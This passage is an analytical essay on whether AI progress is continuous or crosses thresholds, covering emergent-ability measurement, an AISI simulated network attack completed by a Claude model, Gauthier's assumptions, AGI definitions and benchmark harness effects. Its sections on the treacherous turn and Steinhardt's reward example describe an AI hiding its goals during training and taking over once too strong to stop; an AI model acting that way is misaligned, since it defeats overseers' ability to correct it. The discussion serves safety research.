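Between 2022 and 2023 the argument from scale became a dispute about measurement. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as computing power increased by several orders of magnitude, until the score jumped in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

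The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later did better than chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. They proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the jump comes from the way researchers score them. Suppose that an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

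| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.1% |
| 0.8 | about 11% |
| 0.95 | about 60% |

The model in the top row already gets half its steps right, but it would probably score zero on a hundred-question test. A researcher who saw only the final scores would report that the small model lacked the ability and the large one had suddenly gained it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance rose smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, depended on two ways of scoring. One required the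 output to match the target exactly, and the other gave full marks if the model's first choice was correct and none otherwise. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that a test without partial credit can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that the probability smaller models assigned to the right answer rose with size even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this could not fully explain the jumps, since it did not predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

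*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested that the finding might end the concern about unpredictable models. Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in the paper itself. They wrote that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

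Later work supports that caution. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of examination questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold for the examination questions remained when the researchers used continuous measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Once the loss had passed the threshold, however, performance improved gradually instead of jumping.

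Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Developers start training from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size, trained on the same addition task, split into a group that could handle longer sums and a group that largely could not. The same ability can appear to grow smoothly with size or to arrive all at once, depending on which runs a researcher plots.

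Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside such models for the cause. They followed ten training runs at each of five sizes and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct next word or digit, a measure with no threshold built into it. When the model had to continue a repeated sequence, this probability stayed very low and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training, at a different point in each run. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Copying only the new patterns into a version saved just before the jump produced most of the ability at once. Some abrupt changes are therefore real. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and the tasks were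 very simple. A practical skill that depends on hundreds of such small abilities might still improve smoothly, because those abilities would not all arrive together.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes researchers as divided over how unpredictable leaps in AI abilities are. The history partly supports both the continuity and the discontinuity views. Many apparent jumps would not have surprised anyone who had measured the individual steps, but choosing the right measure in advance requires knowing which ability to look for.

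### A steady index and a completed attack

The same ambiguity appears in measurements of the most capable systems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on this index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch found that the pace quickened in 2024, and put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. But the index shows no jump close to the size that the discontinuity view might lead one to expect.

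Average scores across many tests can rise steadily while a particular ability crosses an important threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that it would take human experts 20 hours. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the news site The Decoder. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

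Going from 16 to 22 steps is a sizeable but unremarkable improvement, yet within a few months the models went from completing no attacks to succeeding in most attempts. The arithmetic of the ten-step answer explains much of this change. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a system would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to complete 3 attacks in 10 and about 98.4% to complete 6 in 10, so an improvement of about two percentage points on each step would double the number of successful attacks.

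By the same arithmetic, a system that averages 16 steps should complete about one attack in five, but Opus 4.6 had completed none. That could be bad luck over a small number of attempts, or the later steps could be harder than the early ones. The underlying trend did not give a reliable forecast either. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 departed so sharply from AISI's earlier trends that forecasting had become uncertain.

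Completed attacks matter most to a company's security staff, since an intruder who gets through half the network and stops does far less harm than one who takes control. The average number of steps completed could still have warned them that a full attack was getting closer. This suggests that societies still need to prepare early when progress is gradual, because harm can begin abruptly even when the skill behind it grows gradually. But it also means that a test designed for weaker systems was already measuring the right thing. Because the test was long enough to leave room for improvement, AISI could notice when a model first completed the attack without needing a new theory of intelligence.

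### Gauthier's horses and cars

A second worry is that engineers may build advanced AI quite differently from current systems. The computer scientist Jon Gauthier raised it in 2018, after a workshop on technical problems in AI safety. He had noticed that many researchers assumed their work would help with far more capable systems later on, and he thought they were overlooking this possibility.

He compared the situation to city transport. In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand horses for moving people and goods. Their manure blew about as dust in dry weather, ran through the streets when it rained, and attracted flies that spread typhoid. Businesses sprang up to sweep crossings, cart the manure away and turn dead horses into glue. A sensible planner would have put money into better ways of removing waste, since no growing city could then do without horses. Then electric trams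 and motor vehicles replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared. Cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which the planner could hardly have foreseen.

Gauthier drew two lessons from this. Researchers may be working on a problem that will not exist, as the planner was with manure, or they may have the right problem but a remedy that works only with the old technology. People in the 1890s worried about runaway horses, for example, but their remedies had nothing in common with airbags. He therefore thought the value of present safety research depends on how long the present way of building AI will last. He listed nine assumptions behind it that he considered open to change, and he expected most to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, they stand roughly as follows.

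| Assumption on Gauthier's list | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and then release it | Mostly holds. A released model's parameters usually stay fixed, though agents can keep notes and use long records of earlier work. |
| Systems learn by reinforcement, one step at a time | Holds. Developers use it heavily after a first stage of training on text. |
| Data come from a stable source | Weaker. Users, websites and other AI agents react to what a system does. |
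| A system chooses from a fixed set of actions | Holds in form, since a language model picks one piece of text at a time from a fixed vocabulary. |
| Designers specify beforehand what each action will do | No longer holds for agents that write and run their own programs. |
| Learning proceeds by many small adjustments | Holds. |
| A model has a fixed number of parameters | Holds. |
| Systems pursue separate tasks or objectives | Partly holds. One model does many jobs, but much of its training still consists of tasks with scores. |
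| Probability theory is the framework for learning | Partly holds. Models produce probabilities, but developers seldom design them as explicit probabilistic reasoners. |

The learning methods have mostly lasted, but the assumptions about how people use them have weakened or no longer hold. In 2018, many safety researchers worked with small artificial worlds where a program could move left or right, and they knew exactly what each move would do. In AISI's simulated network, a model can attempt anything a person at a keyboard could. Methods for changing a network's behaviour through training were more likely to survive these eight years than methods that relied on a complete list of possible actions.

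Eight years is a short time, and the next change in model design may go deeper. Baherwani and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, with MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design that has no attention mechanism. On one artificial task, MLP-Mixer was better by an order of magnitude at learning which earlier items mattered. They do not claim that it would do well on ordinary language. But if developers abandoned attention, they could no longer copy attention patterns from one version of a model to another or use other tools that read those patterns.

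Several colleagues told Gauthier that safety research might survive a change of technology. He agreed about its philosophical parts but remained unconvinced about the rest. His own example suggests that the colleagues were partly right. Cart drivers kept to one side of the road long before there were cars, and motorists still do. Rules for a situation, such as two vehicles meeting on a narrow road, can outlast the machines they were first made for. Removing manure was also worth paying for at the time, because it protected people from typhoid whatever came later. Gauthier's argument counts against remedies that depend on the details of a machine, but it applies much less to laws and institutions.

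This worry also depends on timing. His point can be put in terms of Christiano's *p*, the probability that researchers are working on the design that developers will use. If advanced AI is forty years away, *p* for any present design may be small, but if it is five years away, the technology has little time to change first. People who expect AI to advance very quickly therefore have less reason to share the worry, unless they think AI systems will themselves invent the replacement design.

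### Strategic behaviour and the treacherous turn

If AI systems only became larger or used a new technology, engineers could still test them and learn from their mistakes. The third argument concerns systems for which this no longer works.

The best-known name for this problem, the "treacherous turn", comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI system with its own aims cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off, and acts on those aims once it is too strong to stop. Bostrom imagined a society with long experience of AI accidents, in which more intelligent systems have always turned out to be safer. People there have solid statistical grounds to expect the next system to be safer still, but that inference fails for a system that can understand why it should behave well until people can no longer stop it.

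Steinhardt worked through a version of this in his series. Suppose that developers train a system to score highly on a reward *R\**, but the system maximises some other quantity, *R*, over the long run. If it acts on *R* during training, it scores badly on *R\**, and training alters it so that it will no longer pursue *R*. If it instead does what *R\** rewards, it looks perfectly trained to the developers, training leaves it mostly unchanged, and it can pursue *R* after release. With a thousand rounds of training and a million rounds of use afterwards, a system that gives enough weight to the future gains a great deal by forgoing *R* in the first thousand.

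Steinhardt did not think events were likely to follow this script exactly. The example assumes a perfect optimiser, which no neural network is, and real training is noisy enough to keep changing even a system that scores well. A reader asked why a system would come to pursue a separate goal at all, and saw no justification for assuming it would. Steinhardt's first reaction had been that machine learning didn't work that way. He came to distrust that reaction because it rested on two weaknesses of the systems he knew, poor long-term planning and poor understanding of their own situation, and greater scale might remove both. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, would be one sign that the second weakness was disappearing.

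In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI combined the argument from strategy with the argument from scale. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities begin to generalise to many new fields at once while its alignment does not. Methods that had kept weaker systems aligned would then all fail at about the same time. His precedent was human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors to leave descendants, but when humans became able to build cities and do science, that goal guided their behaviour much less, and they invented contraception.

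Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that this history is no evidence for a sharp left turn. Evolution acts slowly, and on genes. Humans and apes learn nearly everything they know within their own lifetimes, and for most of the past nearly all of that learning was lost when the individual died. Human abilities rose suddenly when culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, so that thousands of years of learning could begin to accumulate. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the trained network directly and already feed it much of what human culture has produced, so there is no comparable store of lost learning that a system could suddenly begin to use.

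Pope's reply seems to rebut the analogy. It doesn't rule out a sharp left turn, since AI systems might improve quickly for other reasons, such as doing AI research themselves. But without the human precedent, Soares's prediction depends on a theoretical claim about how abilities and aims generalise, and experiments on present systems can provide evidence about that claim.

### One chance to succeed

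Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Soares make the full case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that modern AI systems are grown rather than built, because developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, without knowing what the numbers do. They argue that this process is unlikely to produce exactly the aims the developers wanted. Their central argument about transfer is that people can learn from failures while AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, but once that changes, a failure may kill everyone. Developers can run experiments only before that point, and their method has to work on the first attempt after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts extensively on the ground, but they cannot reach the probe to repair it after launch, and many probes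 have been lost for reasons nobody had foreseen.

Paul Christiano had already answered Yudkowsky on this point in 2022. He agreed that an AI takeover was a serious danger and that people might get only one attempt at some critical stage, but he argued that they could still learn useful things beforehand. Researchers can deliberately try to produce deception or reward hacking in systems too weak to do harm with it, and see which remedies work. He also expected AI systems well short of the most dangerous kind to transform research first, including alignment research, so that people would reach the critical stage knowing more than they do today.

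Some reviewers of the book raised a related objection. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that a sharp division between a time when people can learn and a time when it is too late makes most sense if AI improves very suddenly, and that the book does too little to show that it will. The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book relied too heavily on a sudden jump in capability, and that a long series of increasingly capable systems would provide a good deal of evidence. The MIRI side answered that the argument does not need a sudden jump, because however small the steps, some system will be the first that could succeed in taking over, and everything people have learned by then will have come from systems that could not.

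That answer is correct, but it is too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. Every bridge must carry its full load for a first time, and engineers still have good grounds for confidence in most new bridges, because materials under a heavy load behave much as theory and lighter loads would suggest. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems are predictable in this way. Their ordinary errors probably are, given how far some empirical findings have generalised. But a system that behaves well only because it is weak would not be, since gaining the power to succeed would change what it did.

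In his defence of experiments, Steinhardt conceded that if people already had a deceptive AI much more intelligent than themselves, they could not rely on measurements of it and would be in deep trouble whatever they did. He saw the task as making sure that training never leads to such a system. On this view, present research is useful because it is done while measurements can still be trusted.

Steinhardt's model for approaching a dangerous threshold was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago. A pile with 56 layers of uranium would do nothing, but one with 57 layers, if left alone, would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Watching what smaller piles did to bystanders would not have revealed the danger. But Fermi had a theory of the reaction and measured its progress as the pile grew, so he knew where the threshold lay, and he had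 cadmium rods ready to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. He ran the pile at half a watt for a few minutes and shut it down. The example shows that work before a threshold can be enough even when there is no room for error, but also how much that work may have to achieve. Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had no equivalent of Fermi's theory, measurements or rods, although he thought they could develop them.

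Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will manage this in time, and they conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere. So even they regard some preparation now as essential. Such a treaty would require states to know where the most powerful computers are and to inspect one another's data centres, and officials would have to learn to do both while AI systems are still weak.

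### Decades of change within a few years

Advanced AI might also develop too quickly for present preparations, even if it deceives no one. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, estimated from past examples that a new AI capability takes six months to five years to go from first appearance to general use. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Governments took over a year to reach a full policy response to COVID-19, and after decades of effort they were still struggling with climate change. Steinhardt also expected delay within the industry, because a flaw in the data behind a few large models is hard to correct once many products depend on them.

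William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, took this much further in their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI systems can do research, and their numbers and abilities grow far faster than the human scientific workforce, they might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. If the past hundred years had been compressed in this way, governments would have had to deal with nuclear weapons within months of first hearing about nuclear physics, while other inventions of similar importance were arriving. AI might speed up laboratory work, but elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would speed up much less.

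Alignment alone would not solve the problems that advanced AI brings. Perfectly obedient AI systems could help a small group seize control of a state, because a leader who could staff the army and the civil service with machines would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. They could also help design new weapons of mass destruction. Societies would also face decisions they have not faced before, such as who may claim resources in space and whether some digital minds deserve moral consideration.

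MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems cannot be left for advanced AI to solve, because the chance to act will have gone before AI advice is good enough or widely enough trusted. They accept that other problems can wait, since advanced AI will be far better than people at working out what to do. Safeguards against a seizure of power must exist before anyone is in a position to attempt one. Rules for sharing resources in space are easier to agree on while nobody knows who would gain most from breaking them. Governments also need officials who understand AI, and AI tools that help those officials reason and decide, before the pace of change increases, because a ministry that has never used such tools is unlikely to start using them well during a crisis.

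This social version of the discontinuity view therefore implies that present work can help much more than the argument from strategic behaviour suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on an acceleration that may not happen, because experiments, factories and supply chains could hold research back however many AI scientists there are. But little would be lost by following much of their advice if they turned out to be wrong, and some of it overlaps with near-term policy. An independent court that can stop a government from misusing automated surveillance today would also make it harder for someone to take power with the help of much more capable systems. Other near-term policies, such as a rule about how a recruitment program must rank applicants, may be worthwhile but would not make this harder.

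## The view that no single threshold separates the two

People who hold the continuity and discontinuity views disagree about how much AI will change, but most of them measure the change on a single scale from present systems to AGI and beyond. People who hold the third view use more than one scale, because a simple AI system can have permanent effects and a very capable one can cause a problem that people can fix quickly.

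### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors use "near-term" and "long-term" for four things, each a matter of degree: capabilities (how advanced the AI system is), impacts (how far into the future its effects reach), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the effects might be). Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with motives, such as the presentists' distrust of speculation and the futurists' concern with the highest stakes.

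Four issues show where the usual division works and where it doesn't.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased risk scores in criminal courts | Existing AI | Mostly immediate | High | Serious for defendants, limited for society |
| People cease to expect privacy | Existing AI | Decades, perhaps permanent | Moderate | Large but not catastrophic |
| An AI-driven attack shuts down a power grid | Existing AI or slightly better | Days to months | Moderate | Very large |
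| People lose control of a superintelligent system | Far beyond existing AI | Permanent | Low | As large as possible |

In every column, the court scores are near-term and loss of control is long-term. Privacy and the power grid are near-term in some columns and long-term in others, so a single label for either would leave out part of the problem. Some entries are debatable. For example, if biased scores send more people from one district to prison, that district may still be poorer a generation later. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality.

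Applications that depend on personal data may already be changing what people expect to keep private, and that change could last even if AI does not improve. A privacy law passed this year could therefore help in the long term whether or not it would still work on AGI, much like the security standard for refrigerators.

Two categories would be enough if the four dimensions always varied together. They are related, since someone who wants to work on the largest possible effects usually has to accept a good deal of speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research among the issues with mixed entries, but they don't count how many such issues there are. Classifying issues also can't settle which ones matter most. Someone who thinks help should go first to the worst off will probably work on social justice however the issues are classified.

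### The middle range

Many of the issues with mixed entries lie somewhere between today's problems and the most extreme ones. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, tried to say where this middle range begins without using a date or a level of intelligence. They noticed that current AI fits into decisions that existing people and organisations already make. A program advises a doctor or a court, or it replaces a driver, and everyone can still see whose decision it is. Parson and colleagues thought this was true only because such products were the easiest to sell. In the middle range, AI does more than fill existing roles, which can happen in three ways:

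- AI does roughly what someone does now, but on a scale that changes the effects in kind. If one recruitment program screened applicants for nearly every large employer in a country, a person it rejected would have nowhere else to apply, and personnel managers would lose the power to make exceptions.
- AI takes over something that no single person or organisation decides. Prices result from millions of separate choices, but a system that coordinated production across whole industries could set them deliberately.
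- AI does something that nobody does at present, perhaps because nobody can. For example, it might work out separately for each citizen what would make that person exercise more, or obey more.

The middle range ends when AI begins to act on its own aims. Until then, people develop and direct it to a substantial degree, though its effects may already be transformative.

Seth Baum questioned both borders of the middle range in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). He wrote that near-term AI arguably operates on a large scale already, and that very advanced AI would not necessarily escape human control. His first objection seems right, because recommender systems choose what billions of people see next. The middle range had therefore arguably begun before Parson and colleagues described it.

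Their criterion is still useful for judging whether a law will transfer to advanced AI. A rule that makes a doctor liable for following bad software depends on a doctor making the decision. The rule could still work if the software improved greatly, but it would apply to nobody if AI took over something a market used to do.

The middle range is also harder to study than either end. Researchers can use records of present effects, and they can reason about a superintelligent system by stipulating its capabilities and assuming that these outweigh everything else. In a later paper with the same title, Parson (2020) points out that neither method works well for the middle range. He proposes studying the people and organisations whose decisions shape AI: what they want, what they know and how they respond to one another.

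Baum defined medium-term AI differently, as whatever lies between near-term and long-term AI. He counted AI as near-term if it already exists or its developers have a clear path to building it, and as long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence. He therefore kept the AGI threshold as the upper border but used feasibility for the lower one. He recognised that this has some odd results. The United States plans to fly its B-52H bombers through the 2050s, and if engineers installed today's targeting software in them, that software would still count as near-term AI thirty years from now.

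Baum asked whether presentists and futurists might both care about the medium term. They might, but it could also be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. Their interests overlap on autonomous weapons. Presentists ask whether these weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, which medium-term AI might do better, and futurists worry that they could contribute to an arms race towards AGI.

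He found the strongest support in governance institutions, because they last. The United Nations Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members it acquired after the Second World War. He found the evidence on cooperation among AI developers ambiguous, but saw considerable potential in military and national security bodies, which plan decades ahead. He relied on his own analysis and did not ask any presentists or futurists what they thought.

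For companies, the answer depended on what Baum called "AGI profit–R&D synergy", where research towards AGI makes money along the way. If it does, companies have a financial reason to continue that may conflict with the public interest. Baum left open whether this would happen, but the research has at least led to revenue. OpenAI, whose declared goal is AGI, sells its newest models to individual subscribers and businesses.

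### The Collingridge dilemma

The middle period may also be the best time to act. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology writer David Collingridge, is that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects while it is new, or change them once they are plain. A city without cars can put its roads anywhere, but its planners can only guess what traffic will be like. Fifty years later they know, but whole suburbs depend on where the roads are. Parson and colleagues explain that using a technology both reveals its effects and creates groups with an interest in keeping things as they are.

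The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* applies the dilemma to both camps. Work on current systems tends to react to mistakes that have made the news, such as racial bias in parole scores. Work on human-level AI starts early enough but is too abstract to give much guidance on what to do now. The essay proposes looking 5–15 years ahead. Effects at that distance should be close enough to current research to anticipate, but far enough away that nobody depends on them yet.

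The reasoning is good, but a fixed number of years doesn't fit it very well. If progress is as compressed as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, even five years ahead might be too far for anyone to foresee. A technology becomes hard to change when many people depend on it, which can happen slowly or quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: someone builds a system with a certain ability, people put it to use, and society measurably changes. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took another two to four decades to rise. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months.

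The best time to act is probably after someone has demonstrated an ability but before many people rely on it. That period might last twenty years for factory robots and a few weeks for a feature in a popular chatbot. In the chatbot case, a government would need its legal powers ready before the demonstration.

### AGI as a milestone and AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most direct case against an AGI threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, they say, because the atomic bomb's explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

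They argue that the consequences would not be immediate, because a technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. For the same reason, they don't expect a country that builds AGI a few months before its rivals to gain a lasting advantage.

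Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears about loss of control by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, such as proving a theorem. Power is its ability to change the world around it, for instance by ordering materials or directing experiments. Power depends on the access people give the system, so they can keep even a very capable system as a tool under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so, with regulation where those reasons are too weak.

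Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could reliably recognise AGI except in retrospect. Some definitions refer to its effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. No laboratory test can show whether AI would outperform medical researchers, for example, because that depends partly on whether the law lets it experiment on patients. Other definitions refer to a humanlike inner understanding, which is hard to observe. The most common ones refer to test scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful.

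They admit one important exception. AI systems that could improve AI without limit might have sudden effects, so they want early warning of this ability. But a system could meet a definition of AGI without having the ability, or the other way round.

The essay is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument that AI is a "normal technology". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the phrase isn't meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that institutions will have to respond to effects nobody can foresee. They call their policy resilience, meaning the ability to adapt when something unexpected happens, rather than relying on predictions or trying to prevent every harm. The original paper, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy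 goal in itself. In practice this includes independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and AI tools for the people who defend computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control.

If this view is right, much of the work on today's AI problems will also help with advanced AI. A government that learns to deal with one surprise will be somewhat better at dealing with the next, whatever causes it. But people need time to recover between surprises, so much of the case for this view depends on AI being adopted slowly.

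The argument from slow adoption applies better to the economy than to attacks. A hospital has to wait until software is reliable, because one bad error can kill a patient. An attacker whose system succeeds only some of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated network, can try again, and needs only one copy of the system. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that dangerous capabilities can matter before widespread use. The distinction between capability and power has a similar weakness, because a system that is good enough at breaking into computers can use that capability to gain power by taking access that nobody gave it.

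Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects do not show that a technology is like earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and that this already sounds very much like AGI.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor still part from *AI 2027*

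The sharpest opposition came from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The organisation expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it called this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. But when members of the two groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a workshop in July 2025, they found none.

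*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by the two sides, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that existing AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

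Narayanan and Kapoor had denied that AGI marks a discontinuity, but here they accept that a strong enough version of it would. Still, neither side treats strong AGI as a sharp line. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last few human skills take a long time to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can reach strong AGI only by working in the real world and learning from it, which would limit the pace.

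The two sides still disagree about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* side sees current models as early signs of it, and in November 2025 its three signatories gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a laboratory to produce strong AGI by enlarging language models, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

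The two sides also draw different conclusions about safety. Both want ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails. But *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats alignment as essential. In July 2026 six authors, including two of those who signed the statement, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Their plan, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), was to slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept more openness, but slowing research to delay superintelligence is much closer to the drastic measures they oppose.

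People who disagree completely about the threshold can still support the same audits and government expertise. They don't agree on policies that make sense only if strong AGI is near.

### GPT-6 Astra and two scores for one model

A test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrated how hard it is to tell when AI has reached a threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation had released the test, ARC-AGI-3, in March. An AI system receives a series of unfamiliar games without instructions and has to explore each one, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. The test is meant to measure how well a system copes with something new, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

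Earlier models had done very badly, with scores of 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI suspected that the harness was the cause. The harness is the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. When the company let its GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long records, the model solved all six levels.

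ARC Prize tested Astra with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and reports a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Willison notes that Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and that this cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the top of the scale. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, also of ARC Prize, as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the test.

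Both scores are defensible. People playing an unfamiliar game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that denies a model this memory may underestimate it. But a comparison between companies is fair only if every model gets the same harness. The same model scored well below the maximum in one setting and close to it in the other, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is a property of a system and its surroundings together.

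Astra's results are less helpful to their wider argument. Even on the Standard harness, the best result rose from below 1% to 62.7% within months, so an ability can improve very quickly even if nobody can say when it amounts to AGI. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-signatories had already thought it possible that AI would match the best humans on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, but they agreed that high scores on such tests would not mean AI could reliably book a flight.

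### "All tasks at expert level"

Supporters of the AGI threshold can reply that a test of unfamiliar games was never the right definition. Sarma and colleagues list a stricter definition from forecasting research, which requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This definition is coherent even though AI abilities are uneven. A system that outperforms the best experts at chess and programming but does worse than them at organising a journey does not yet qualify, because it has to match them at virtually every task.

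Averages are less reliable for this purpose. Sarma and colleagues describe another scheme that divides intelligence into ten areas and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. If all ten areas count equally, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%.

The strict definition answers the objection that AGI is meaningless, but it also makes AGI a very late warning. A system doesn't qualify until its weakest abilities are good enough, and its strongest abilities may make it dangerous before then. The program in the example can't plan a trip, so it isn't AGI, but it is already better than the best programmers and could be a serious threat to computer networks.

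Small changes in the definition also have large effects on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A ministry that chose the second wording would think it had 69 more years. In RAND's 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with the definition of AGI they used and how much time they thought they had.

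### Separate levels for separate dangers

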